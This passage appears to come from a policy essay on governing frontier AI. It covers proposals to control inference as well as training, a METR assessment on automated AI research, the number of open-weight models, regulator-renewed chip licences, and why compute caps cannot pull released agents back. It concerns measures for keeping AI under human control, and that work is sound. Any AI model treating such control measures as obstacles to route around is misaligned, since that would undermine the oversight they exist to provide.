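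Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governments must control inference as well as training if developers have already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run, or one that can automate much of AI research. By METR's assessment, Anthropic's models of July 2026 may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Timing matters most for models whose weights are public. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, and they accept that governments can't stop people from using those already released. Aguirre suggests chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their permission. But the stricter checks would apply to clusters of about a thousand H100s or more, and a single agent needs far fewer. A cap adopted now could limit the competence of future models, but it could not bring available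 agents back below a floor that public models have already passed.
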